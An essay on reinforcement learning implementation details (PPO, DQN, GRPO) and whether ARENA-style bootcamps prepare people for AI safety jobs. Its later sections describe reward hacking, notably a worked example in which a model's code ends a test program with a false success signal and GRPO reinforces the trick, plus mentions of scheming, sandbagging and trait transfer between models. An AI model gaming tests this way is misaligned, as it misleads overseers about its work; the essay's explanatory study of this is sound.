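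Deep Q-learning often comes next. In *pong from pixels without reading pong from pixels*, a diary on LessWrong, a learner trained an agent with a neural network written from scratch, then took Achiam's advice and moved on to the deep Q-network, the algorithm DeepMind had used to play Atari games. The network predicts the return of every possible action, and the agent mostly takes the action with the highest prediction. Training moves each prediction towards a target, which is the reward just received plus the discounted prediction for the best next action. If the reward is 1, the discount factor is 0.99 and the prediction for the best next action is 50, the target is 1 + 0.99 × 50 = 50.5. If the episode has ended, there is no next action, so the target is 1.

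A reinforcement learning program has to detect when an episode has ended. Roderick, MacGlashan and Tellex (2017), in *Implementing the Deep Q-Network*, reproduced the Atari results and named termination conditions among the details that the original paper had not covered in much detail.

### PPO's clipped objective

A plain policy gradient uses each batch of experience for one update, then discards it. Reusing a batch would save a lot of computation, but Schulman, Wolski and colleagues (2017) warn in *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms* that it often leads to destructively large changes in the policy. PPO, the algorithm they introduced, limits what the agent can gain from changing its policy too much.

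The program records the probability of each action at the time the agent took it. During the updates it computes the ratio r, the action's new probability divided by the recorded one. PPO maximises the average of

min( r × A, clip(r, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) × A )

where the clip function replaces any ratio outside the limits with the nearest limit. A common choice for ε is 0.2, which sets the limits at 0.8 and 1.2.

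| Ratio | Advantage | Unclipped term | Clipped term | Objective | Gradient |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | +2 | 3.0 | 2.4 | 2.4 | Zero |
| 1.5 | −2 | −3.0 | −2.4 | −3.0 | Lowers the probability |
| 0.5 | +2 | 1.0 | 1.6 | 1.0 | Raises the probability |
| 0.5 | −2 | −1.0 | −1.6 | −1.6 | Zero |

In the top row, a good action has already become 50 per cent more likely. The objective is 1.2 × 2 = 2.4 for any ratio above 1.2, so the gradient is zero and the update doesn't push the probability any higher. In the next row, a bad action has become more likely. The minimum is the unclipped −3.0, which still depends on the ratio, so the gradient pushes the probability back down. Clipping therefore removes the incentive to go further in a direction that already looks good, without blocking corrections.

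This formula is easy to get wrong. PyTorch's optimisers minimise a loss, so a learner has to negate the objective. Many programs negate both terms first, and must then take the larger instead of the smaller. If the learner forgets to change min to max, the top row gives −3.0 instead of −2.4, and the update keeps raising the probability of an action that it should leave alone. The second row gives 2.4 instead of 3.0, and the update no longer makes a needed correction. The mistake reverses the rule in all four rows. The program still runs, and because every ratio starts at exactly 1, the first update after each batch is the same as in the correct version.

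### A time limit that looks like a failure

CartPole is a standard first environment. The agent pushes a cart left or right to balance a pole on it, and earns a reward of 1 for each step. An episode ends when the pole falls or the cart leaves the track. Gym also cuts the episode off after 500 steps, and in the version of Gym that most PPO code was originally written for, the program receives the same "done" signal in all three cases.

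A learner who treats every "done" as a real ending computes the wrong value target for the best episodes, which stop at the 500th step with the pole still balanced. At a discount of 0.99, a pole that stays balanced forever is worth 100, so the correct target at that step is 1 + 0.99 × 100 = 100, but the program uses 1. The agent's input contains the position and speed of the cart and pole but not the time step, so states that look identical get very different targets. If the network predicts 100 for the final state, the last action gets an advantage of 1 − 100 = −99, and the policy update makes that action less likely even though it kept the pole upright.

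When a time limit ends an episode, the program should estimate the value of the final state, according to *The 37 Implementation Details of Proximal Policy Optimization* (ICLR Blog Track, 2022), a guide to reproducing OpenAI's official PPO results. Leaving out this estimate causes no trouble until the agent is good enough to reach the limit. The learner then sees a run succeed and start to fluctuate, and will probably suspect the learning rate. Comparing the program with OpenAI's official code doesn't help, because that code contains the same mistake, and the guide's own code keeps it to match the original.

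### Details that decide results

Reinforcement learning researchers spent several years finding out how much such details matter. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning that Matters* (2017), Henderson, Islam and colleagues ran TRPO, the algorithm that PPO simplifies, ten times on a simulated running robot called HalfCheetah. They changed only the random seed, the number that fixes a program's random choices. They then split the runs into two groups of five and averaged each group. The difference between the two learning curves was statistically significant (p = 0.0016). Some papers at the time averaged fewer than five runs.

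They then compared three published TRPO programs on the same robot with the same settings. After two million steps, the average return was 1,939 for the original code, 834 for a second version and 205 for OpenAI's. PPO was just as sensitive to network size. On Hopper, a one-legged robot, a larger policy network cut PPO's average return from 2,790 to 61.

In *Implementation Matters in Deep Policy Gradients* (2020), Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues investigated why PPO beat TRPO. They found nine additions in OpenAI's PPO code that the PPO paper barely described or left out, such as rescaling the rewards and gradually lowering the learning rate. They tested the first four in all 16 combinations, with five seeds and a range of learning rates for each, and found that PPO needed three of them to reach its best scores. For the main comparison, they trained both algorithms with and without such additions,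 using at least 80 agents for each estimate.

| Average return | Walker2d | Hopper | Humanoid |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO with additions | 3,292 | 2,513 | 806 |
| PPO without | 2,735 | 2,142 | 674 |
| TRPO with additions | 3,050 | 2,466 | 1,030 |
| TRPO without | 2,791 | 2,043 | 586 |

On Hopper, the additions raised PPO's return by 17 per cent and TRPO's by 21 per cent, and the two algorithms' returns with the additions were within 2 per cent of each other. The choice of algorithm mattered more on Humanoid, where TRPO did better.

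Clipping turned out to matter less than its fame suggests. Schulman's team had scored several versions of PPO on seven simulated robotics tasks, with 0 for a random policy and 1 for the best result. Clipping at 0.2 scored 0.82, and removing it scored −0.39, though a single robot was responsible for the negative sign. Engstrom and colleagues removed the clipping but searched for the best set of additions, and got 2,867, 2,371 and 831 on the three robots. This was better than plain PPO with clipping on all three, and close to full PPO on two. The comparison slightly favors the version without clipping, since full PPO used OpenAI's fixed set of additions. They also found that the ratios regularly went past the limits. The first step after each batch starts from a ratio of 1, where clipping has no effect, and a large step can take the ratio past the limit. The zero gradient in the table above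 then doesn't bring it back.

In the acknowledgements, the researchers thank a colleague for finding a bug in their first version of PPO and TRPO, so even people who study implementation details professionally make these mistakes.

Of the 37 details in the ICLR Blog Track guide, 13 apply to any task, nine to Atari games, nine to robots, five to networks with memory and one to actions with several parts. OpenAI had changed its own code without changing the name. On the Atari game Breakout, the version used for the PPO paper scored about 275, a 2018 revision scored 114, and the 2020 version scored 409. When the pixel values were not divided by 255, the first update changed the policy enormously. Another detail is pressing the fire button at the start of a game, and nobody at DeepMind or OpenAI seemed to know where it came from.

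A learner who copies all 37 details will copy some that do nothing. The guide cites research in which clipping the value network's loss didn't help and may have hurt. Results are also less chaotic now, because several libraries match the 2020 version and score about 400 on Breakout. A learner can aim for that score, which is this exercise's closest equivalent to GPT-2's published parameters. It is a coarse test that takes hours of computing to run.

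*Cleanba* (Huang, Weng and colleagues, 2024) showed that a common distributed design, in which some processes run the agent in its environment while another updates the network, can give irreproducible results even when all the settings are identical.

### The same algorithms on language models

Learners who go on to language models apply these algorithms to text. The state is the question plus the tokens written so far, and each action is the next token. The episode ends when the model produces its end marker or reaches the length limit, and the model usually gets a reward only then.

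In reinforcement learning from human feedback, the reward comes from a second network, the reward model, which is trained on people's preferences between answers. The reward model is reliable only for text like its training data, so the objective subtracts a penalty when the model being trained drifts from the original language model. For a maths problem, a simple program can check the final answer, so there is no reward model to mislead and researchers often drop the penalty. In *The N Implementation Details of RLHF with PPO*, Huang, Liu and Von Werra (2024) went back to OpenAI's 2019 code for training on human preferences and again found important details that people often overlook.

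Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training*, found a more recent example in GRPO, the method DeepSeek used to train its reasoning model R1-Zero. GRPO has no value network. It samples a group of answers to the same question and computes each answer's advantage as its reward minus the group's average, divided by the group's standard deviation. It also divides each answer's total by its number of tokens.

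Both divisions have side effects. Dividing by length favors longer wrong answers. If two wrong answers each have an advantage of −1, and one is 100 tokens long and the other 1,000, the push against each token is 0.01 in the short answer and 0.001 in the long one. Liu and colleagues argue that this may partly explain why R1-Zero's answers grew longer throughout training, which many people read as a sign of deeper reasoning. They also checked several popular open-source versions of PPO for language models and found the same division in all of them, although PPO's formula doesn't contain it. They guess that programmers carried it over from pretraining code, where every text has the same length and the division does no harm.

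The other division, by the standard deviation of the rewards, changes how much each question counts. If one answer in eight is right, the standard deviation is about 0.33, so the division triples the advantages. If four are right, it is 0.5 and the advantages only double. Liu and colleagues consider the extra weight on very hard and very easy questions a bias, and their corrected version, Dr. GRPO, removes both divisions.

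*DisCO* (2025), a later paper, disputes how much this repair achieves, because Dr. GRPO still weights each question by p × (1 − p), where p is the share of right answers. The weight is 0.11 when one answer in eight is right and 0.25 when four are, so questions that the model nearly always gets right or wrong count for less. By this standard the repair makes matters worse, since with the division the weights would be 0.33 and 0.5, which are proportionally closer. The two papers judge the weights by different standards: Liu and colleagues compare GRPO with the plain policy gradient, while *DisCO* treats any dependence on difficulty as a fault.

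*Rethinking the Design of Reinforcement Learning-Based Deep Research Agents* (2025) found no clear performance gain from Dr. GRPO over GRPO and left the reason as an open question, so the practical difference may be small. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide to this training, presents Dr. GRPO and two other popular variants as GRPO with one or two terms changed. PPO's formula is still the usual reference point, even in *Clipping-Free Policy Optimization for Large Language Models* (2026). Someone who has coded PPO can probably see what such changes do fairly quickly, but so can someone who has worked through the algebra.

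Some details that affect results have nothing to do with the algorithm. Liu and colleagues tested Qwen2.5-Math-7B on five maths benchmarks before any reinforcement learning, using different prompt templates around each question. The model averaged 38.2 per cent with no template and 0.0 per cent with the template from DeepSeek's paper. A training run that uses DeepSeek's template can therefore show a large improvement while mostly recovering an ability that the template had hidden.

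### Eight months on one paper

In *Lessons Learned Reproducing a Deep Reinforcement Learning Paper*, Rahtz (2018) describes his experience reproducing the paper in which OpenAI and DeepMind trained agents on human feedback instead of an ordinary reward. He expected the side project to take three months, which he thought was pessimistic, but it took eight. The computing cost about $850, even though he had free use of a university cluster.

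Getting the code to work on a supposedly simple environment took him four times as long as writing it. Training kept failing, and he needed a couple of months to find out that he had forgotten to normalise the observations that went into the reward predictor, the network that learned from human feedback. The predictor's accuracy looked fine throughout. His clue was that an unrelated change, feeding in the difference between video frames, helped far more than it should have. Subtracting frames happened to blank out the background, which pointed to a scaling problem.

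He had another bug in his dropout code, which switches off random parts of a network during training. When he fixed it, training stopped working completely. Settings he had believed were reliable succeeded in only one run out of three when he tried them again.

Rahtz says that he had to change how he debugged. Trying the first idea that comes to mind is efficient when a test takes seconds, but it uses up a week when each run takes ten hours. He learned to spend up to an hour, and sometimes days, working out what could be wrong before starting another run, and to keep a detailed log of his guesses. *how to tame your deep rl* (2025), a personal blog post, similarly advises saving every change in version control and never changing two things at once.

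*Reinforcement Learning with OpenAI's Spinning Up* describes an easier experience with ready-made teaching material. The learner spent about 360 hours over six months, with the first three months on prerequisites and the last three on implementing the main algorithms.

### What a library user would miss

The strongest argument for implementing reinforcement learning algorithms is that it gives practice at diagnosing runs that fail without an error message. Rahtz reported that he became more confident at recognising common mistakes and that his workflow improved a lot. It is less clear that he needed to write the algorithm himself to gain these skills. Henderson's very poor PPO runs on Hopper used OpenAI's code, and a library user whose agent scores 61 also has a failure to diagnose. Libraries can also report useful warning signs, such as how random the policy still is, which Rahtz found far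 more sensitive than the reward.

Learners who write the algorithm themselves can make mistakes inside it, like the reversed min or the false ending. Having made them, they know where to look in someone else's code. But Rahtz advised against writing the reinforcement learning algorithm yourself when it is only one component of a larger system, because you can never be sure which part is broken. That suggests doing the exercise on its own, in an environment where a library's version already works.

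Learners also get to see an agent exploit a badly specified reward. Henderson and colleagues describe a simulated swimming robot that can earn a return of about 130 by curling up and flailing. Its learning curve rises as it would for a robot learning to swim, and the difference is visible only on video, so they recommend showing videos of the trained agent alongside its score.

A language model can do something similar when its reward has two parts. The appendix to *EFRame* (2025) describes what happens when GRPO rewards both correct answers and short ones. If every answer in a group is wrong, the correctness reward cancels out and only length affects the advantages. Suppose four wrong answers earn brevity bonuses of 0.1, 0.05, 0.05 and 0. The average is 0.05 and the standard deviation is about 0.035, so the shortest answer gets an advantage of about +1.4, which is more than a correct answer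 gets in a group where half are right. Because GRPO divides by the standard deviation, a tiny bonus can strongly push the model toward short wrong answers.

Writing GRPO makes this arithmetic hard to miss. But for learning how agents exploit bad rewards, writing the reward matters more than writing the algorithm. An agent will exploit a bad reward just as readily when a library trains it, and a learner can see this by designing a reward, running a standard PPO implementation and watching videos of the agent.

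None of these works tested either claim on learners. Henderson, Engstrom and Liu measured programs, and they found that small mistakes have serious consequences, but not that writing PPO teaches people to find them. The evidence about people here comes from diaries, and the most detailed one is mixed. Rahtz wanted to get better at research, but concluded that he had mainly become a better engineer. He thought the harder part of research was coming up with ideas that were both interesting and tractable, and that reading influential papers and writing critiques of them might have helped more. For people who want both skills, he suggested finding a paper with clean code and building an extension to it.

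## Are these the skills that safety research needs?

Rahtz's doubt that engineering practice had made him a better researcher applies to the whole curriculum. Safety research includes several different jobs, and building a transformer by hand prepares people for some much better than others. Job advertisements are a fair guide to what the work involves, although they don't show how much time each duty takes, and organisations write them partly to attract applicants.

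### Interpretability

Interpretability researchers spend much of their time running a model on chosen inputs and recording its activations, the intermediate numbers it computes, then guessing which activations matter and changing those to see whether the output changes. Activations depend on the input, while the model's parameters stay the same.

The AI Security Institute (AISI), the UK government's research body for the risks of advanced AI, listed example projects in its *Research Engineer/Research Scientist* advertisement, which closed in June 2026. They include using such methods to detect misbehaviour that a model's outputs don't reveal. The advertisement also mentions tools such as probes, which are small classifiers that take activations as input. Members of a four-month fellowship run by Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, released software that partly traces the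 steps a model took towards an answer. Users test a guess about those steps by changing an internal value and watching the output.

Suppose a researcher wants to know where GPT-2 small works out which city a landmark is in. The researcher runs the prompt "The Eiffel Tower is in" and saves the residual stream after each block. Then they run "The Colosseum is in", which has the same number of tokens, and partway through they replace the 768 numbers for the last token, "in", with the saved ones. If the model now favours "Paris" over "Rome", the saved numbers carried information about the city.

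Someone who has built GPT-2 can predict two of the results. Before the first block, the overwriting does nothing, because the numbers for "in" depend only on the word and its position, which are the same in both prompts. After the last block, it always gives the Eiffel Tower's answer, because the model computes its next-token scores from those 768 numbers alone. Only the results in between are informative. A researcher who didn't know this could wrongly conclude that the last layer stores the locations of landmarks, when the same edit would give the same result for any fact.

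This is the kind of safety work that the transformer exercise fits best, but the researcher in the example never writes a layer and could use a library that gives access to the activations by name. ARENA's designers seem to see the exercises similarly. According to *How ARENA course material gets made*, the interpretability exercises should follow currently active research, while the first chapter and some of the reinforcement learning material are only meant to establish theory and lay groundwork.

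### Evaluations

An evaluator mostly works outside the model. *Member of Technical Staff, Evaluation Execution*, from METR, a non-profit that measures what AI systems can do and how risky they are, lists the duties of the people who run its tests. They connect a model to an agent scaffold (software that lets it use tools over many steps), run it on tasks, and check the results carefully. They also design graphs, write up conclusions for AI companies and regulators, improve the software for the next round, and keep track of several evaluations at once.

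Evaluation work can move quickly. Apollo Research, a London organisation, advertised an engineering job with a January 2026 deadline that involved running evaluation campaigns every couple of weeks on models from the major labs. Apollo studies scheming, in which a model appears to be aligned but isn't, and can evade human oversight. In an earlier advertisement, METR, another evaluator, wanted researchers to design test tasks, check them against the performance of human participants, and measure how much a model's score changes with different ways of drawing out its abilities.

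Evaluators can often use a model only through a company's public interface, which takes and returns text, so they cannot see the residual stream or change a layer. The tokenizer and the code that samples text are the hand-built components closest to this work, and mistakes in them can have large effects. In Liu and colleagues' tests, the wrong prompt template alone cut a model's maths score to zero.

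METR requires its evaluators to debug from logs and to spot bugs in transcripts, the records of what a model wrote and did. Suppose a model completes 40 of 100 tasks. Nothing crashed and the score looks reasonable, but the evaluator reads the 60 failures and finds 15 in which a broken network connection stopped the model from downloading a file it needed. Counting those runs as failures gives a score of 40 per cent, dropping them gives 47, and running them again could give anything from 40 to 55.

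This is a silent error, like a missing causal mask. People who have debugged silent errors in their own networks may be quicker to distrust a plausible number in an evaluation. But teachers can't take this kind of transfer between tasks for granted, though they often hope for it. Reading 60 transcripts closely is more direct practice at catching errors in evaluations.

### Training models with planted flaws

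Some researchers train a model to have a particular flaw so they can study it, and call the result a model organism, after the mice and fruit flies that biologists use. They prepare training text, fine-tune an existing model on it (train it a little further), check that the model has the flaw, and then test whether other methods can find or remove it. AISI's team has run auditing games on sandbagging, which means deliberately doing badly on a test.

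In one project, Anthropic's fellows had a "teacher" model that preferred owls generate sequences of numbers. A "student" model trained on those numbers also came to prefer owls, even though the numbers had nothing to do with birds. The effect persisted after careful filtering of the data, but appeared only when the teacher and the student came from the same base model.

Whether the result of this work means anything depends on the details of the training loop. Suppose the teacher loves owls because of an instruction at the top of its prompt. If the training script copies that instruction into the student's text and computes the loss on every token, the student learns directly to write sentences about loving owls. The loss falls normally and the student prefers owls, but that result is unsurprising. The usual GPT exercise computes the loss on every token, so a learner who reused that loop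 unchanged would already have half of this bug. Knowing what a loss is helps here, and so does the habit of printing a few training examples and reading them.

### Reinforcement learning environments

An environment for a language model consists of a task, some tools, and a program that computes the reward. Researchers write these environments, start training runs, read transcripts during training, and try to tell whether a rising reward reflects skill or cheating. Apollo Research's *Research Scientist/Engineer (Science of Scheming)* describes research on how reinforcement learning produces models that seek reward, notice when they are being evaluated, or develop unwanted preferences. AISI's team has reproduced a related finding that models that learn to cheat for reward become misaligned more broadly.

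Suppose the task is to write a function, and the reward is 1 if the testing program finishes without reporting an error. If the model's code runs inside that program, the code can end the program with a success signal before any test has run. If one answer in a group of eight does this and the other seven are honest failures, the average reward is 0.125 and the standard deviation is about 0.33. GRPO then gives the cheating answer an advantage of about +2.65 and each honest one about −0.38, so the next update makes the trick more common.

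A learner who has written GRPO will recognise this arithmetic, but the algorithm is working correctly and the researcher has to fix the testing program instead. Apollo also values experience closer to the exercise, in people who have trained language models by reinforcement learning and dealt with everything from failing graphics chips to "debugging learning instabilities", the sort of work that took Rahtz months.

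### Theory and governance

Theoretical work consists mainly of reading, defining terms, writing arguments or proofs, and looking for holes in them. A typical question is whether training can distinguish a model that has the intended goal from one that behaves well only because it expects to be checked. If both give the same outputs on every training example, they get the same loss, so the loss alone can't distinguish them. Seeing this requires knowing only that the loss depends on outputs. It is harder to work out whether gradient descent is more likely to produce one than the other. That requires knowing a good deal about how networks learn, and writing a small engine teaches only a little of it.

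A risk-modelling job at the AI Security Institute is near the theoretical end of safety research. The institute wanted familiarity with existing research on loss of control, deception and oversight, and listed hands-on experience of training or testing language models among the extras. Redwood put more emphasis on practical skills, recommending its bootcamp to many future theorists.

Governance research produces papers and advice on how companies and governments should manage AI. The governance team at Apollo Research wrote the chapter on loss of control in the International AI Safety Report 2026, and a primer on internal deployment, which is a company's use of its own models inside the company. A memo on internal deployment must explain that a model can act as soon as the company's staff run it, so a rule that applies only from the day of release comes too late. Its author needs to understand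 the difference between training, running and releasing a model, but doesn't need to have written the code for any part of one.

In the last quarter of 2025, John Teichman of MATS Research, which runs a fellowship pairing newcomers with experienced safety researchers, interviewed 23 hiring managers, research leads and funders. For governance jobs, they reported a shortage of people who understood how government works, including which agencies exist and how officials make policy, and said many technically strong candidates lacked this knowledge. This finding is less certain because Teichman had fewer interviews on governance than on technical work, but it gives no reason for future policy researchers to spend a week on backpropagation.

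Some introductory programmes require much less. MIT's *Week 0*, the optional preparation for an AI safety reading group, expects participants to be able to explain at a high level how neural networks are trained and describe the basic architecture of a transformer. It calls a playlist of about two hours by the mathematics channel 3Blue1Brown "fully sufficient" for both. Karpathy's 150-minute video on building micrograd is an optional extra, and most participants can skip the whole week. The group aims for conceptual understanding rather than hands-on expertise, so its standard suits a future policy researcher but would leave an interpretability researcher badly underprepared.

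### What employers and fellowships ask for

Between late 2025 and mid-2026, the organisations that hire for these jobs described their requirements in some detail. Their advertisements include those above, the version of Anthropic's fellowship notice with a January 2026 deadline, and Apollo's *Evals Research Scientist / Engineer*, which closed in October 2025. Several of the jobs involve Inspect, an open-source framework for running evaluations.

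| Position | Main requirements | Welcome extras |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic Fellows | Fluent Python, a strong technical background, quick implementation of ideas | Machine learning research, work with language models, deep learning frameworks |
| AISI Model Transparency, scientist | Hands-on language model research, code for experiments (PyTorch or Inspect, for example), research taste, supervising AI agents | Interpretability methods, alignment evaluations |
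| Apollo evaluations | Empirical research on scheming, control or evaluations, clear writing, steering language models, Python engineering | Inspect |
| Apollo science of scheming | Strength in one or several areas, such as fast experiments, ideas about scheming, software engineering or reinforcement learning on language models | None listed |
| METR evaluation execution | Software engineering, speed, attention to detail | Research taste, writing, project management |

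None of these advertisements mentions writing backpropagation or a transformer, but they do mention PyTorch as a tool applicants should be able to use. Anthropic says its fellows don't need a doctorate, earlier machine learning experience or published papers, and that successful fellows have come from physics and mathematics. In September 2026, USC Viterbi's *Apply Today Anthropic Fellows Program* (2026) told engineering students that the main technical requirement was strong Python.

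This is only modest evidence against the exercises. Employers list the skills they want and leave applicants to learn them. An applicant who has built and trained a transformer has practised Python and PyTorch, and Anthropic's selection process includes technical assessments that a weak programmer would presumably fail. The advertisements are stronger evidence against the idea that the exercises are enough.

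Apollo's interviews closely follow the tasks of the job and include no general coding puzzles. It suggests that applicants prepare with hands-on evaluation projects, such as building tests of AI agents in Inspect. Its chief executive, Marius Hobbhahn, once built transformers with his girlfriend to test their readiness for safety work. The advice has changed with the job, since Apollo says in both advertisements that it isn't hiring for interpretability.

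The advertisements also differ on how much research judgement a newcomer needs. AISI requires its scientists to have good research taste, which it describes as identifying what matters, choosing productive directions and avoiding dead ends. METR treats taste as a bonus for the people who run its evaluations. METR (2026) said in its job feed that it was mainly hiring for that group, where execution and engineering count for more than research science. For its research jobs, METR looks for people who reliably notice "important but subtle methodological limitations" (*Member of Technical Staff, Research*). It judges candidates mainly by work tests.

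Teichman's interviews fit this mixed picture. His interviewees still considered deeper, bootcamp-style technical training important, but they also wanted people who could navigate a large existing codebase, quickly understand its infrastructure, coordinate with colleagues, and write code suited to how long it would be used. Writing a small transformer from scratch gives hardly any practice in these skills. Research taste was perhaps the most essential skill and the hardest to develop. Because senior researchers have little time to supervise juniors, organisations rely most on evidence from someone they trust who has worked directly with the candidate.

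Teichman describes his report as a synthesis of impressions, not a quantitative study. MATS also runs the kind of mentored research programme that such findings support, although its interviewees said three-month fellowships are often too short to identify truly independent researchers.

An earlier MATS study, *Talent Needs of Technical AI Safety Teams* (yams, Jones et al., 2024), drew on 31 interviews and sorted researchers into connectors, who create new lines of research; iterators, who run experiments on existing ones; and amplifiers, who help other researchers get more done. In 2024, safety teams at the largest AI companies wanted iterators more than amplifiers. Teichman still found a strong preference for iterators, but most of the technical organisations expected connectors to become more valuable within two years, as AI takes over more of the routine experimental work. If that forecast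 holds, the skills closest to the bootcamp exercises will lose value. MATS has not formally checked how well its 2024 findings held up.

### The proposal to replace the exercises with research sprints

*A Proposal for a Better ARENA* argues that ARENA's exercises remove the uncertainty that makes research hard. The exercises are small and self-contained, with one right answer and a supplied test to confirm it, whereas safety research involves directing one's own coding, designing experiments, setting up infrastructure and deciding what is worth doing. The proposal was written by a research manager at MATS who had been a participant and a teaching assistant at ARENA and had helped to teach ARBOx, its two-week offshoot.

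The author's example, from reinforcement learning and training generally, is that ARENA's participants mostly use the course's hyperparameters, which are settings such as the learning rate that training doesn't adjust. They have no time to tune these settings or to learn how to tell whether a bad one is making a run fail. The same goes for collecting and cleaning data and for choosing and managing graphics chips.

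The alternative is four one-week research sprints, on interpretability, evaluations, model organisms, and a topic or software project of the participant's choice. An optional week beforehand would cover working with AI coding tools, estimating computing needs, running code in isolation and managing a project. Researchers from a programme such as MATS would mentor participants for a week at a time. ARENA and ARBOx already end with a short project, but the proposal would give projects much more time.

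The proposal would still require applicants to show that they know ARENA's material, perhaps through an automated quiz, so the disagreement is narrower than the title suggests. JamesH, one of ARENA's organisers, said he would expect four weeks of sprints to be more effective if everyone arrived knowing the material, but he doubted that enough people would, because people generally struggle to work through it alone. He also thought the field had many research programmes and relatively few that build skills, so replacing one that builds skills would be a poor trade. He welcomed sprints as a separate programme, but said that running them well for people at an early stage would probably take more teaching support.

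James Lester, who has worked on admissions and evaluation for ARBOx, broadly agreed with JamesH. He would be very excited to see the sprints, but as a next step after the exercises. Another commenter worked out that a disciplined person doing one ARENA notebook every two weeks would need most of a year to qualify.

The author replied that people can get most of a notebook's value without finishing it. At ARENA, the author worked on two of the five large interpretability notebooks and later helped teach the others after skimming the opening of each. This suggests that much of the curriculum can be skimmed. But explaining a key idea to someone who is stuck is easier than using the method on an open question, which is the skill the author says matters.

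One commenter predicted that sprint participants would arrive rusty and spend much of the week catching up, so the organisers would have to supply specific projects of 20 to 30 hours with concrete goals. The organisers would then be making some of the decisions that the proposal wants participants to practise making. The author replied that ARENA's participants are further along than critics assume, and that most could already do a solid sprint. Neither side had data on this, and the author admitted that they hadn't really justified the claim that sprints would do more good, beyond deferring to an experienced researcher's advice.

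The strongest support for the proposal came from sturb, a former participant who had since completed MATS. Sturb thought most people in AI safety would be much better off doing ARENA than not, and rated its materials highly. But the mental training from solving its problems had not significantly improved sturb's own research. Sturb attributed the programme's value largely to the people, the confidence and the collaborative setting, and knew excellent interpretability researchers who had never done anything like the notebooks. Sturb thought the really hard parts of research were taste, good experimental design and asking the right questions. ARENA mainly taught coding, the part most exposed to automation by AI agents.

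This is one person's account of their own development, and people are poor judges of where their abilities came from. A researcher who reads an attention pattern correctly may not remember learning how in an exercise. Sturb did consider the lessons on how transformers work and a few parts of the interpretability material significantly more important than the rest, and thought that most of the really valuable content would fit into a week. Anyone who later needed another part of the course could learn its core in about a week.

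When asked about someone who seemed more than capable of learning interpretability alone, JamesH said ARENA was probably not the best use of their time if they mainly wanted better interpretability skills. He thought it could offer them more in reinforcement learning and evaluations, and in the project week with advisers.

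## What do bootcamp participants gain, and how good is the evidence?

ARENA's organisers also survey everyone who finishes the course, once before it starts and again on the last day, and publish the averages. These show large gains, especially in reinforcement learning, but they are all based on participants' own estimates.

### Ratings from ARENA 8.0

ARENA ran its eighth round, ARENA 8.0, in London from 25 May to 26 June 2026. Of 571 applicants, 27 started and 26 finished. Twelve of the 26 held or were working towards doctorates, and eight already had AI safety work or research experience. After an optional opening week, participants spent one week on transformers and interpretability, one on reinforcement learning, one on evaluations, and the last on projects.

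All 26 rated their own skills out of 10, with 1 for a complete beginner and 10 for a complete expert.

| Skill | Before | After | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neural network fundamentals | 5.7 | 8.0 | 2.3 |
| PyTorch | 4.3 | 7.0 | 2.7 |
| Building a one-layer toy transformer from scratch | 6.6 | 9.2 | 2.6 |
| Interpretability overall | 3.7 | 6.4 | 2.7 |
| Identifying circuits (parts of a network that do a particular job) | 4.3 | 7.9 | 3.6 |
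| Reinforcement learning overall | 3.0 | 6.0 | 3.0 |
| Building a deep Q-learning agent | 3.3 | 7.9 | 4.6 |
| Building a PPO agent | 2.9 | 7.6 | 4.7 |
| Evaluations overall | 3.7 | 7.3 | 3.6 |
| Designing an evaluation | 5.0 | 8.1 | 3.1 |

Participants' final self-ratings were highest for the toy transformer. Sixteen people gave themselves a 10, so the other ten must have averaged about 8. But participants also started higher on this skill than on any other in the table, which suggests that many could have made a fair attempt before they arrived. One participant said the day spent building GPT-2 felt like learning "months of work in just a few hours".

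Ratings for building PPO and deep Q-learning agents rose by more than 4.5 points, while the rating for reinforcement learning as a whole rose by only 3. Both increases could be accurate, because someone who has just written PPO has direct evidence that they can, but the same week also introduces them to a large field, most of which they haven't studied.

The results from the interpretability week are harder to interpret. Some participants reported that they and others got only about halfway through the material, yet the average rating for identifying circuits rose from 4.3 to 7.9. Half of the material may give most of the benefit, or the ratings may depend as much on how familiar a topic feels as on what people can do with it.

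### Three weeks alone, or one

ARENA also asked participants how long they would have needed to learn the same content to the same level on their own. Their estimates averaged 2.6 weeks for fundamentals, 2.4 for transformers and interpretability, 3.3 for reinforcement learning and 1.3 for evaluations. The total is 9.6 weeks, compared with four weeks of teaching.

The gap between reinforcement learning and evaluations fits what participants do in each week. In reinforcement learning, they write algorithms whose mistakes rarely show in the loss, and an experienced teacher can spot in minutes a bug that might take a beginner days to find. In the evaluations week, they write test questions, connect models to tools and learn to use Inspect, much of which a capable programmer can learn from documentation. So the course seems to save the most time where participants build algorithms by hand, and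 very little in evaluations, the subject closest to the jobs that METR and Apollo advertise.

But evaluations may look quick to learn alone because the week on them leaves out the hard part. Participants found that week's exercises less polished than the earlier ones and got less immediate feedback from them. Some wanted clearer guidance on what separates a strong evaluation from a weak one, including how to think about baselines and statistical significance. A supplied test can't easily check these matters of judgement. Only one of 26 participants chose evaluations as their favourite part of the curriculum, compared with eight for reinforcement learning and nine for interpretability.

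Participants also suggested additions to ARENA. Agentic coding workflows, in which a person directs an AI agent that writes, runs and revises code, were among the most frequent requests. The others were red teaming (attacking a model to find its weaknesses), scalable oversight (ways of supervising systems that people can't easily check themselves) and more on AI control (limiting the harm an untrustworthy model could do). ARENA promised only to weigh these requests against its existing commitments.

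### Earlier rounds

ARENA asked broadly the same questions in the three previous rounds. Each cell gives the average rating before and after.

| Round | People | Interpretability | Reinforcement learning | Building a deep Q-learning agent | Evaluations | Weeks to learn alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARENA 5.0, April–May 2025 | 28 | 3.4 to 6.1 | 3.2 to 6.4 | 4.0 to 8.2 | 3.9 to 7.5 | 9.3 |
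| ARENA 6.0, September–October 2025 | 27 | 3.7 to 6.1 | 3.2 to 5.8 | 4.2 to 7.6 | 4.2 to 7.0 | 10.8 |
| ARENA 7.0, January–February 2026 | 29 | 3.7 to 7.0 | 4.0 to 7.0 | 6.1 to 9.3 | 4.5 to 7.9 | 9.4 |
| ARENA 8.0, May–June 2026 | 26 | 3.7 to 6.4 | 3.0 to 6.0 | 3.3 to 7.9 | 3.7 to 7.3 | 9.6 |

Small differences between rounds mean little, because ARENA's own figures for the same round sometimes differ by as much. It gives the final interpretability rating for ARENA 8.0 as both 6.3 and 6.4, and the starting rating for ARENA 6.0 as both 3.4 and 3.7. The table excludes ratings from autumn 2024, when 33 participants rated themselves out of 7 and only at the end. That group estimated that learning the same material alone would have taken 10.2 weeks.

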